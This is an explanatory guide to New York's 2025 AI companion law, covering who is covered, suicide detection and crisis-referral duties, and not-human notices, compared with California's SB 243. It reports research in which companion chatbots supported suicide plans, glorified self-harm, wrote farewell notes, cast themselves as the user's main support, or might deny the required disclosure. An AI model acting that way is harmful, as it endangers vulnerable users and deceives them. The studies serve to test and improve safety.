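# New York's 2025 AI companion law: self-harm detection, crisis referral and disclosure

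## What the law is and which chatbots it covers

Article 47 of New York's General Business Law regulates AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a friendship, romance or other human relationship. It took effect on November 5, 2025. Businesses that offer these chatbots in New York must make reasonable efforts to detect users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, refer those users to crisis services, and remind all users that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general enforces these duties and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York was the first state to put special obligations on such chatbots. California's law took effect eight weeks after New York's.

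The ABA Journal describes companion chatbots as programs that offer friendship and advice and learn a user's preferences, so that a relationship seems to build slowly. Single-purpose bots help people navigate a product or website. On Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, people design their own characters or role-play with ready-made ones. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the app and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He died by suicide that February after what the suit described as a monthslong emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. The suit also alleged that the platform did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm, KION reported. Other families brought similar cases, and in January 2026 the two companies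 agreed in principle to settle several of them. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. New York's lawmakers were also reacting to reports that companion bots had held sexually explicit conversations with teenagers and encouraged them to hurt themselves or others, Newsday reported when the law passed.

### From Assembly bill to budget

Governor Kathy Hochul included safety features for AI companions in her State of the State proposals on January 14, 2025, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media (2025) welcomed the self-harm requirement the same day. On March 13, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced a separate bill on the subject, A6767 (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A6767*, 2025). The Assembly passed it within two weeks. The Senate did not pass it, and it went back to the Assembly in January 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (*A 6767*, 2025).

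The law passed as Part U of a state budget bill, S3008C. (Some guides cite A3008C, the Assembly's identical version.) The New York State Assembly's *A03008 Summary* lists it between provisions on ski-pass agreements and online retailers' refund policies. In the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (2025), Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, said the budget's chatbot provisions came from two of her bills. Assemblymember Alex Bores, another supporter, argued in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that guardrails for the technology existed but that "not every company has been as focused or diligent" about using them. For the industry's side, the same report cited Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who had presented AI companions as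 a help to people with fewer friends than they want.

Lawmakers passed the budget on the night of May 8, and Part U became law on May 9. Companies had 180 days to prepare. When that period ended in November, Hochul sent AI companies an open letter reminding them of their new duties. She wrote of "a time of unprecedented loneliness" in which young people turn to AI for friendship. Attorney General Letitia James said she would not hesitate to hold companies accountable for "unsafe AI products", according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

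A6767 and the enacted budget text are easy to confuse because both create an Article 47 called "Artificial Intelligence Companion Models", with sections numbered 1700 to 1704. A6767 was much stricter. It defined AI companions more broadly and required a protocol for users who spoke of physical or financial harm to others, as well as for suicidal ideation and self-harm. It also fixed the wording of the notice to users, in capitals of at least 16-point type, and gave injured people a right to sue. None of these stricter terms are in the enacted text, which the legislative archive AGORA reprints in full as *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). Under the enacted law, operators choose their own words for the notice, and only the attorney general can sue.

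Some compliance guides still present the bill's wording as the law. PlainStamp's *New York AI Companion Models*, a page from an automated compliance service last checked in May 2026, names A6767 as the enacting bill and tells operators to announce in capitals that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". Its sample search also lists the rule as mandatory for customer-support chat, which Article 47 excludes. *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, is mostly accurate but also says the notice must describe the AI as a program that cannot feel human emotions. An operator that used the bill's notice would probably still comply, because it states that the companion is a program and not a human being, which covers what Article 47 requires. But a company that relied on the bill to decide whether the law covers its product could reach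 the wrong conclusion.

### The coverage test

The law's definitions are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), the official text. A company can work in order through the purpose of the design, the features, the exclusions, and the meanings of "operator" and "user".

The law defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". Such relationships include, but are not limited to, intimate, romantic and platonic interactions and companionship. The definition covers both generative AI and AI that infers emotion from a person's writing, voice, facial movements or gait.

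The system must simulate the relationship by doing three things:

1. It retains information about earlier interactions or sessions, and about the user's preferences, to personalize the exchange and encourage continued engagement.
2. It asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user.
3. It sustains an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

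The statute joins these features with "and", so a system that lacks any of them is not an AI companion. For example, a chatbot that retains information or asks how its user feels, but does not do both, is outside the definition.

The law does not define several of its terms. Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight*, another law firm's guide, points to "prior interactions or user sessions" as one of them. If the phrase includes earlier messages in the same conversation, nearly every chatbot retains information of this kind, but if it means only separate conversations, only chatbots with a stored memory do.

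The words about unprompted questions matter more. A chatbot that sends a morning message asking whether the user still feels lonely is plainly asking an unprompted question. The answer is less clear if the user writes that work was awful, and the chatbot sympathizes and asks how long they have felt this way. That question could be read as part of the reply or as going beyond a direct response. Chatbots ordinarily ask follow-up questions like this, so the choice of reading decides whether a great many products are covered. In *Chatbot Laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this feature to be the main limit on the law's reach, because systems that do not ask emotional questions "on their own initiative" may fall outside it. Their phrase fits the morning message better than the follow-up question, but the statute does not settle whether follow-up questions count as unprompted.

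Section 1700 then excludes some systems regardless of their features. It excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service, or strictly to give people information about its products, services and accounts. It also excludes systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity, and any system "primarily designed and marketed for providing efficiency improvements or, [sic] research or technical assistance". There is no exclusion for games, education, therapy or wellness apps. Davis Polk advises companies to assess whether the law applies by comparing their companion products with the exempted uses. That comparison is useful but incomplete, because a product that matches no exclusion may still lack one of the required features and so fall outside the law.

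An "operator" is any person, partnership, association, firm or business entity that operates an AI companion or provides one to a user. The definition also extends to members, affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners, but its wording is clumsy. On the most natural reading, an affiliate or owner is an operator only if it also operates or provides the companion, so a passive investor would not be one. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* stresses that a company can be an operator without having developed the system. A firm that builds a companion app on another company's language model is therefore responsible for the app. It is less clear whether the model's maker is also responsible. Eichen and Leong read all the state chatbot laws as aimed at the business that makes the bot available to the public. But they list five states (Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa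 and Nebraska) whose laws expressly protect the developer of the underlying model, and New York is not among them.

A "user" is any natural person who uses an AI companion for personal use within the state and is not the operator or its agent or affiliate. The definition depends on where the person uses the companion, so it appears to cover a tourist in Manhattan but not a New Yorker on vacation in Florida. The location of the operator's offices does not matter.

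Article 47 applies regardless of the user's age or the company's size. Article 48, which New York added in October 2026, is specifically about minors. Article 47's definition of operator has no minimum revenue or number of users, so an individual who runs a small companion app as a hobby has the same duties as a large technology company.

### Four products

Article 47 covers a romantic companion app that remembers its user's birthday and worries, sends messages to ask how they are coping, and talks with them every evening about their life. The app's whole purpose is to simulate a relationship, it has all the required features, and no exclusion applies. The only real doubt concerns a companion app that waits for the user to speak and never asks an emotional question unprompted. Read literally, the definition does not cover that app, although a lonely user may find it just as absorbing. Relying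 on this reading would be a considerable risk for a company, because a language model can produce such questions whether or not anyone planned them.

A shop's service bot that answers questions about deliveries and returns falls within the customer-service exclusion. It would almost certainly fall outside the definition anyway, since it has no ongoing personal dialogue to sustain. But the exclusion covers only bots used "solely" for customer service, so it would be in doubt if a retailer gave its bot a personality and had it remember customers and ask after their families in the hope of selling them more. The retailer would then have to check the bot's features against the definition. Eichen and Leong note that Georgia and Washington expressly bring a customer-service bot back under their laws if it sustains relationships or draws out emotional responses. New York's law has no such provision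 and relies on the word "solely".

It is harder to tell whether the law covers game characters, because New York has no exclusion for them. California and several other states exempt game chatbots that keep to the subject of the game, so the same character could be exempt in California and regulated in New York. Irvin, Bhargava and Knox (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, describe this mismatch in *AI Companion Legislation in the United States* as a burden on an industry that sells nationally. A traditional character with scripted lines, whom the player answers by picking replies from a menu, is nothing like an AI companion, but studios have begun to use generative AI instead. Irvin and colleagues argue that a role-playing companion could meet some states' definitions if it remembers the player's choices, answers free-form speech and keeps up a relationship over dozens of hours of play.

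New York's definition also requires the character to ask emotional questions unprompted and discuss matters personal to the user. If a fellow knight asks how the hero is bearing up after a battle, the question concerns a fictional person and is probably not a matter personal to the player. The answer changes if the character asks about the player's day at school, or if players can easily lead it to do so. In 2025 Epic Games put an AI-powered Darth Vader into Fortnite, using Google's Gemini model and voice technology from ElevenLabs, and players soon manipulated the character into using profanity and slurs. Irvin and colleagues use the episode to show how hard it is to keep a conversational character on topic, but it does not show that Darth Vader was an AI companion. A studio that wants to stay outside Article 47 has the best chance if it keeps its characters from asking players about their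 real lives and feelings.

General assistants with memory are the most uncertain case and affect by far the most people. Such a product drafts emails, explains tax forms and writes code, but it may also remember what a user said last month about a divorce and discuss it at length. It therefore easily meets the memory and personal dialogue criteria. Whether it counts as asking unprompted emotional questions depends on which of the two readings above applies, and perhaps on the product's settings.

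The first of the maker's two defenses is that nobody designed the assistant to simulate a relationship. Manatt calls the definition "broad" and reads it as covering chatbots that "act as" companions as well as those designed to be companions, which would weaken this defense. The statute's wording is narrower, because "designed to simulate" applies to the whole definition. Still, the attorney general could treat a chatbot's regular behavior as evidence of its design, particularly if the company had tuned that behavior and knew about it.

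The other defense is the exclusion for efficiency, research and technical help. It depends on how the company designed and marketed the assistant, so it can apply even if many people confide in the assistant, and "primarily" allows some other uses. But both the design and the marketing must meet the standard, so a company that builds a tool for work and then advertises it as someone to talk to would have trouble claiming the exclusion. It is also hard to say whether "efficiency improvements" or "research or technical assistance" describes a product that people buy as much for conversation, stories and advice.

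Companies have made this defense harder for themselves. Knobbe Martens cites a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a coming version of ChatGPT that could "act like a friend". It also cites Ani and Rudy, the animated companions that xAI added to its Grok chatbot. Ani on her own looks much like the romantic companion app. Section 1700 uses the term "a system" and gives no rule for a product with several modes, so it is unclear whether Ani brings all of Grok under the law or only the part where she appears.

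Commentators disagree about how broad New York's definition is. Eichen and Leong put New York in the narrowest of three groups of state laws, together with Georgia, Hawaii, Oregon and Rhode Island, whose definitions use the same features. They think California's definition, which depends on what a chatbot can do, probably covers many general-purpose chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) similarly distinguishes New York's "behavior-based" definition from California's "capability-based" one. Morrison Foerster thinks the two states regulate "substantially the same category of systems" and that neither regulates ordinary task-based chatbots. Mitrani, in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, refers to systems "marketed as 'companions'", but in New York's law marketing matters only to the exclusion, not to the definition, so a company cannot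 escape the law simply by avoiding the word "companion".

The text better supports the narrow reading, because that reading gives effect to the "and" and to each of the features. But the state has described the law more loosely. The governor's November 2025 announcement, carried in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025), described systems that "may remember personal details", adapt their personality to the user and keep people engaged, but did not mention unprompted questions. An announcement cannot change a statute, but a company that relies on the narrow reading because its assistant does not ask unprompted questions should be able to show this from its own testing.

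## Detecting suicidal expressions and referring users to crisis services

Section 1701, published in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), bars operators from offering a covered AI companion in New York unless it contains a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" any suicidal thoughts or self-harm that users express. The protocol must at least detect such expressions and refer the user to a crisis service "upon detection". The referral can name the 988 hotline, a crisis text line or another appropriate service.

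An operator violates the law by offering a companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal expressions and referring users to crisis services, so the attorney general does not have to show that any user was harmed. One missed message does not prove a violation, because the law requires only reasonable efforts. The word "contains" suggests that the protocol must operate in the product, so a policy in the company's files would not be enough if the companion did nothing when a user talked about suicide.

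"Addressing" is the hardest word to interpret. The protocol must include detection and referral "but is not limited to" them. The text specifies no further step, so an operator that detects suicidal expressions well and refers users promptly has a good argument that it complies. That argument would be much weaker if its companion displayed the 988 number and then encouraged the user's suicide plan.

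The full text in AGORA leaves the following to operators:

- It sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms.
- It does not require a human to review anything.
- It does not require the chat to stop after a referral.
- It has no rule on what the companion says next, or on repeating a referral that the user declines.
- It does not require testing before or after launch.
- It does not require records of detections or referrals. (California makes operators publish their protocols and report referral counts, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains.)

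An operator must still be able to show that its efforts were reasonable, which is difficult without test results and some records. Mitrani advises companies to build the safeguards into design, deployment and ongoing operation.

### Deciding which expressions count

Article 47 defines self-harm as intentional self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death". A user who mentions cutting themselves to cope should therefore get a referral even if they add that they do not want to die. The law does not define suicidal ideation, but clinicians have scales for it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) adapted one of these, the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, to write test messages at three levels. The mildest is a passive wish to be dead, such as "I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up", followed by active thoughts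 of suicide and then an intent to act. A cautious protocol counts all three, because clinicians consider even a passive wish to be a form of ideation.

Chatbots handle indirect suicidal expressions less well than explicit ones. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, all 10 therapy and companion bots reacted to explicit talk of suicide or violence. But when a simulated girl with depression planned to join her AI friends "in eternity", three bots supported the idea, including both companion bots. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) also found that every model tested handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. An operator can list such signals in advance. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes Sona, a mental health chatbot whose makers told it to look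 for combinations of signs such as hopelessness, feeling like a burden and giving away possessions, and then to ask the user directly about safety.

Role-play is a normal use of companion apps. A user may give a character suicidal lines because the plot needs them, or because the character is a safer way to talk about themselves. Section 1701 covers ideation "expressed by a user", so an operator could argue that a character's lines do not count. Exempting all role-play on that basis would be unwise. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated over 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants and found that newer models had improved greatly with users in obvious crisis but still sometimes had trouble with creative writing and role-play about suicide. A companion can step out of character, ask whether the feelings are the user's own, and refer the user to crisis services if the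 answer is yes or unclear.

Users also talk about a suicidal friend or their own past. One Sona user who got a call from a clinician told interviewers, "I was just talking about my history". A referral does little harm in such cases, but an operator should decide beforehand how to treat them so that its testers and its software apply the same rule.

### Detecting them across a conversation

The cheapest detection method is keyword matching, which searches each message for listed phrases such as "kill myself". It is fast and easy to explain to a regulator, but it misses misspellings, slang and nearly all indirect expressions, and it flags jokes and song lyrics. An operator that used only keyword matching would have trouble calling its efforts reasonable, since better methods are widely available.

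A trained classifier is a separate model that reads a message or a whole conversation and scores the likelihood that the user is at risk. It can recognize phrases that nobody put on a list, but it can also misjudge them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

The companion's own language model can also detect suicidal expressions if the operator trains or instructs it to. It can use the context of the conversation and ask a question when the meaning is unclear. But the model is also playing a character, such as a devoted partner or a fictional villain, and may stay in character when it should not. Detection also gets harder as a conversation develops. On *DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 test conversations written by clinicians and crisis counselors,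 25 leading models averaged 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer exchanges.

Sona combines the last two methods. The chatbot responds to signs of risk during the conversation, and a classifier checks the full transcript afterward. Using only the classifier would be risky for an operator. The referral would follow detection, as section 1701 requires, but the user might already have spent an hour in crisis without one.

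Some warning signs are recognizable only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. OpenAI reported that safe responses in its suicide and self-harm tests improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It did not publish the starting rates, so it is unknown how often ChatGPT still failed these tests. AI companions under Article 47 retain information about their users by definition, so an operator would find it hard to argue that its product can remember personal details but not earlier signs of suicide risk.

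A small company that builds on another firm's model may not get all of that firm's safeguards. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five models on 30 suicide-related questions. The researchers asked each model every question 100 times through the public app and 100 times through the API, the connection that developers use. On the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous to answer, the models gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% of the time through the API. The researchers added no instructions to the API requests, and a developer's instructions would probably narrow the gap. They also measured answers, not referrals. Still, the difference is large enough that an operator should test its finished app rather than rely on its supplier's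 published results.

### Setting the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be before the companion acts. Lowering this threshold raises sensitivity, the share of people at risk whom the classifier flags, but reduces specificity, the share of other people whom it does not flag.

Even very good classifiers produce mostly false alarms when few users are at risk. For example, an app might have 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) express suicidal intent, and a classifier that detects 90% of those 1,500.

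| | At 99% specificity | At 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk whom it flags | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Users at risk whom it misses | 150 | 150 |
| Other users whom it flags | 9,985 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 12% | about 57% |

The example holds sensitivity constant to show the effect of specificity. In practice, an operator that raises the threshold to reduce false alarms will also miss more people.

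OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), also from OpenAI, put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week, so the same share would now be about 1.35 million people. This probably undercounts the users Article 47 covers, because it leaves out milder ideation and self-harm without intent to die. Such estimates also depend heavily on definitions. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 0.21% of 620,699 ChatGPT conversations concerned mental health under a strict definition and 4.90% under a broad one.

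Companion apps may also attract more at-risk people than general assistants do. If 2% of the million users expressed suicidal thoughts, about 65% of flags would be correct at 99% specificity. Operators should therefore estimate what share of their own users express suicidal thoughts before choosing a threshold.

Sona's classifier flagged all 58 conversations with active suicidal ideation in an outside set labeled by clinical experts, and wrongly flagged two of the 309 with no sign of crisis. At those rates, it would flag all 1,500 people in the example and wrongly flag about 6,500 others, so 19% of its flags would be correct. It would probably do worse in real use, because the 309 harmless conversations included no ambiguous ones.

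The example counts each user once, but a classifier that checks every message has many more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages and a user sends 100 such messages a week, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is almost 10%, assuming the errors are independent.

The right threshold depends on what follows a flag. If the companion only shows a short message about 988, a low threshold makes sense, because a miss could lead to a death and a false alarm would only briefly annoy the user. A phone call or a message to a relative is far more intrusive, so it needs stronger evidence. Human review also takes time. At ten minutes each, the 11,335 flags in the first column would take almost 1,900 hours to review.

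OpenAI uses different steps for different levels of risk. ChatGPT shows crisis helplines in the chat. For adults who have chosen a trusted contact, automated systems look for serious danger, and trained staff review the case before anyone alerts the contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the company tries to finish these reviews in under an hour, and the alert contains no chat details. Of these measures, Article 47 requires only the crisis referral to the user.

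### Wording and placing the referral

A referral should name a service and explain how to reach it. "You can call or text 988 at any time" is better than advice to "seek professional help", which probably does not meet the requirement because it names no crisis service. The statute does not prescribe the rest of the wording. A message for someone who self-injures without wanting to die should not describe them as suicidal.

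The companion can give the referral in its own words, or the app can display a fixed card outside the chat. A referral in the companion's voice may feel less abrupt, but the model can omit or soften it. *DistressBench* found that models missed at least one step the clinicians had specified, such as naming the right crisis service, in 35.3% of the conversations where they met every criterion for recognizing the crisis. A fixed card appears whenever the detector triggers it, but the companion may carry on as if nothing had happened. The safest design therefore uses both and tells the model that the card has appeared. In a voice app, the companion should speak the referral, since the user may not be looking at the screen.

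Nepal and colleagues tested how 17 general chatbots respond when a user declines help. A simulated user refused up to 10 times in each of 2,550 scripted conversations. All the chatbots recommended outside help at first, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in their first reply. They differed widely in how they responded to refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, although it asked about the user's safety in every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals but asked about safety in only 2% of its replies. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support.

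Neither pattern is a good model for a companion. People trained in suicide prevention learn to ask what keeps someone from seeking help and to work on that obstacle. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked about such obstacles. A companion could, for example, ask whether the user fears being overheard on the phone and suggest texting 988 instead. This has not been shown to work for chatbots, but it gives the user something new to respond to.

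### Testing the companion

Independent tests have found that companion apps make crisis referrals much less often than general assistants. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) posed as a teenager in crisis to test 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. The scenarios involved suicidal ideation, sexual assault and substance use, and two pediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. The companions referred the teenager to a specific resource in 5 of 45 conversations (11.1%), compared with 22 of 30 (73.3%) for the assistants.

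Those tests took place before Article 47 was in force, but Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran theirs between May and July 2026 for *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Simulated users who either had suicidal thoughts or were planning suicide held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four assistants. Crisis-referral coverage was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the assistants. When the simulated user was planning suicide, 70.8% of the companion conversations contained at least one response that glorified or normalized suicide, helped the plan along or gave harmful instructions.

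These results are alarming, but they do not prove that either company broke New York's law. The simulated users were from Singapore, and an app may behave differently for people in New York. An AI model graded the conversations, although six experts had reviewed the criteria. The results do show that an assistant can recognize a crisis and still respond harmfully. Grok 4.3, one of the assistants, recognized the risk in 85.0% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them contained five or more harmful behaviors.

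Results also depend heavily on the test. According to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, most chatbots gave crisis resources in several simulations of how teenagers talk about suicide. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, it received harmful content 44% of the time. A company that wants an honest result should therefore include:

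- explicit, indirect and fictional expressions, and self-injury without intent to die;
- long conversations, in which the user sometimes refuses help or changes the subject;
- harmless conversations about sad or violent subjects, to count false alarms;
- the finished app, with its characters, memory and voice mode switched on.

More than one clinician should grade the responses, because experts disagree about what makes a good response. In OpenAI's reviews, clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the underlying model. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues compared two versions, the newer one stopped referring users to outside help sooner. Dated results and a record of its fixes would also be the company's best evidence of reasonable efforts.

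### Whether a referral is enough

Evidence from other settings suggests that most people do not act on a referral. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people called a crisis line after seeing its details during an online search about suicide. Programs that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes toward it but have not, on average, made them more likely to seek it. People with severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. Clinicians also tried to contact Sona users directly, starting about 11 minutes after an alert on average, but reached only 31% of those flagged in the first phase of the study and 42% in the second.

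Critics can therefore say that a referral alone is too little. It also doesn't address the rest of the companion's reply. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that Transluce found models increasingly combine help and harm in one response, for instance by urging a user to seek support while also writing the farewell note they asked for.

Referrals might also drive people away from the one place where they feel able to talk. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal ideation and other mental health concerns who turn to chatbots, notes that users may dislike formulaic or redirecting replies, even when those replies are meant to keep them safe. But there is some evidence that users stay after a referral. Of the 56 Sona users in the first phase whom clinicians never reached, 48 kept chatting with the app after it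 showed them crisis resources. They were volunteers in a study, so ordinary users might be quicker to quit.

The case for a minimum duty is strongest for companion apps, because so many of them have failed to give even a basic referral. Complying costs little, and even a low response rate can matter at this scale. If one in 20 of the 1,350 people correctly flagged in the example contacted a crisis line, that would be about 68 people. Referrals may annoy some users, but the law allows companies to write better ones, so this risk doesn't justify omitting them. The duty changes much less for the general assistants that Article 47 may cover, because they already refer nearly everyone who speaks openly of suicide. They differ most in what they do after a user refuses the referral, and section 1701 gives no specific instructions for that situation.

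## Telling users they are not talking to a human, and what California adds

Article 47's other duty applies to every user, whether or not they are in distress. Section 1702 (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice, spoken or written, at the beginning of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. They need not give the opening notice more than once a day.

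### Wording and display

The statute specifies what the notice must state but not its wording. "You are not communicating with a human" plainly meets the requirement. A small "AI-powered" tag under the character's name probably does not, because a user could think a person is writing with the software's help. A sentence in the terms of service also fails, because users do not see it when they start to chat.

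Article 47 does not define "clear and conspicuous", so it is less certain that a permanent label at the top of the screen would comply. A separate message in the chat, or a spoken sentence in a voice app, is safer. Section 1702 requires a notification at particular times, and the governor's announcement, as Flack Broadcasting carried it, listed this duty under the words "Interrupt extended use". A permanent label does not interrupt use, and a user in voice mode may not be looking at the screen. An operator could still argue that a label the user can always see gives notice at the start and at every moment afterward.

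The companion can also contradict the notice, for example by telling a user who asks about it that the company makes it say such things. Article 47 does not expressly forbid this reply, but a notice that the product contradicts is hardly clear. Operators should test for such replies along with their crisis referrals.

### When a notice is due

Davis Polk points out that the law does not say when one interaction ends and another begins. This affects when notices are due. Suppose a user chats from 8:00 to 8:20 and again from 13:00 to 19:30. The operator must give a notice at 8:00, when the day's first interaction begins. The other notices depend on how the operator measures a "continuing" interaction.

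| How the operator measures it | Notices |
|---|---|
| Each visit is a new interaction, and the three hours run from the start of the visit | 8:00, 16:00, 19:00 |
| The three hours run from the last notice, even while the user is away | 8:00, 13:00, 16:00, 19:00 |
| Only time spent chatting counts, added up over the day | 8:00, 15:40, 18:40 |
| Any 15-minute pause ends the interaction, and the user takes such pauses at 15:30 and 18:00 | 8:00 |

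Notices at 8:00, 16:00 and 19:00 fit the law's text best. A user who comes back after more than four hours is ordinarily starting a new interaction, which needs no opening notice because the user has already had one that day. The result is a little odd, since the user goes eight hours without a notice despite chatting for more than three of them.

Law firms summarize the rule differently. Manatt says operators must notify users at the beginning of each interaction, which would add a notice at 13:00 but overlooks the statute's words "need not exceed once per day". Fenwick's guide, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, refers to daily notices "or" notices every three hours, but the statute says "and", so operators must meet both requirements.

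The schedule with a single notice is the one to avoid. An operator that treats every short pause as the end of an interaction could keep someone chatting for six hours that afternoon without a reminder. Section 1702 does not expressly rule this out, but the governor's announcement referred to three hours of "continued companion use", and a person who stops to make dinner and comes back has, in any ordinary sense, continued to use the companion.

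Operators can avoid the question by showing the notice when the user first chats each calendar day, and again whenever the user is chatting and three hours have passed since the last notice. In the example, this gives notices at 8:00, 13:00, 16:00 and 19:00, which satisfies every method in the table with one or two extra messages. Because of the calendar-day condition, someone who sees a notice at 23:00, leaves, and starts a new conversation at 00:30 gets another notice.

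### Whether reminders help

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Assemblymember Alex Bores said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it like a human. A reminder "interrupts that process" before some of them become attached, he said.

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, dispute this in an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They argue that mandatory reminders may be ineffective and could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Laestadius said it would be a mistake to expect reminders to do much for users who "knowingly seek out a chatbot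 for conversation".

Some people may confide in a chatbot because it is not human. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that users believe a chatbot will not judge or tease them, or turn a whole school or workplace against them. This belief encourages them to disclose more, which leads to attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen the bond that Bores wants it to interrupt. According to WUWM (2026), the two researchers also worry that people who feel safer with a machine may tell it intimate things without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

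These arguments are plausible, but they do not measure the effects of New York's notices. Laestadius said the evidence "does not currently support" the idea that reminders prevent attachment, which is a weaker claim than saying reminders fail to prevent it. According to Michigan State University (2026), the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word the reminders. The most useful study would randomly assign companion users to receive the notices or not, then compare the two groups' attachment and distress over several weeks.

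Others defend disclosure on different grounds. Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* argues that chatbots should stop pretending to be human because attachment leads people to trust their answers too much, and teenagers with little experience of relationships may be especially easy to manipulate. An essay in Undark recommends replacing one-time disclosures with frequent reminders during a conversation, including that the system has clear limits.

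If users are entitled to know what they are talking to, the opening notice is justified even if it changes nobody's feelings. This entitlement matters most where a realistic voice could fool someone. It is a weaker reason for repeating the notice every three hours to a person who designed the character. The case for repetition depends much more on Bores's theory, which so far has little support.

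Laestadius and Campos-Castillo still think reminders can be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully, and section 1702 leaves some room for this. Because it sets only a maximum gap between notices, an operator can give one early but cannot postpone it, even when the user is in crisis. If a user starts to talk about suicide shortly before a notice is due, the app could combine it with the referral: "You're not talking to a human here, but you can reach one now by calling or texting 988." It is uncertain whether this wording would comfort anyone, but it seems kinder than just telling the user that no human is there.

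### How SB 243 compares

California's SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) describes New York's transparency and safety provisions as similar to California's. The table compares the duties in New York's law (text from AGORA) with those in California's (text from LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*, 2025). An asterisk marks duties that California has repealed as of January 1, 2027.

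| | Article 47 (New York) | SB 243 (California) | Stricter law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Designed to simulate a sustained relationship through three listed features | Gives adaptive, human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs | California, since it covers more chatbots |
| Exclusions | Customer service, internal business use, and tools primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help | Bots used only for customer service and listed business or technical purposes, game bots that keep to the game, and some voice-activated speakers | California for general assistants, New York for games and speakers |
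| Disclosure that the chatbot is not human | To every user, at the start and every three hours | To any user if a reasonable person would be misled, and to all known minors* | New York |
| Break reminders | None | Every three hours for known minors* | California |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors from certain content* | California |
| Suicide and self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect and address what users express, with a crisis referral | A protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing such content, with a crisis referral | California on the chatbot's own words, New York on detection |
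| Publication of the protocol | No duty | Details on the operator's website | California |
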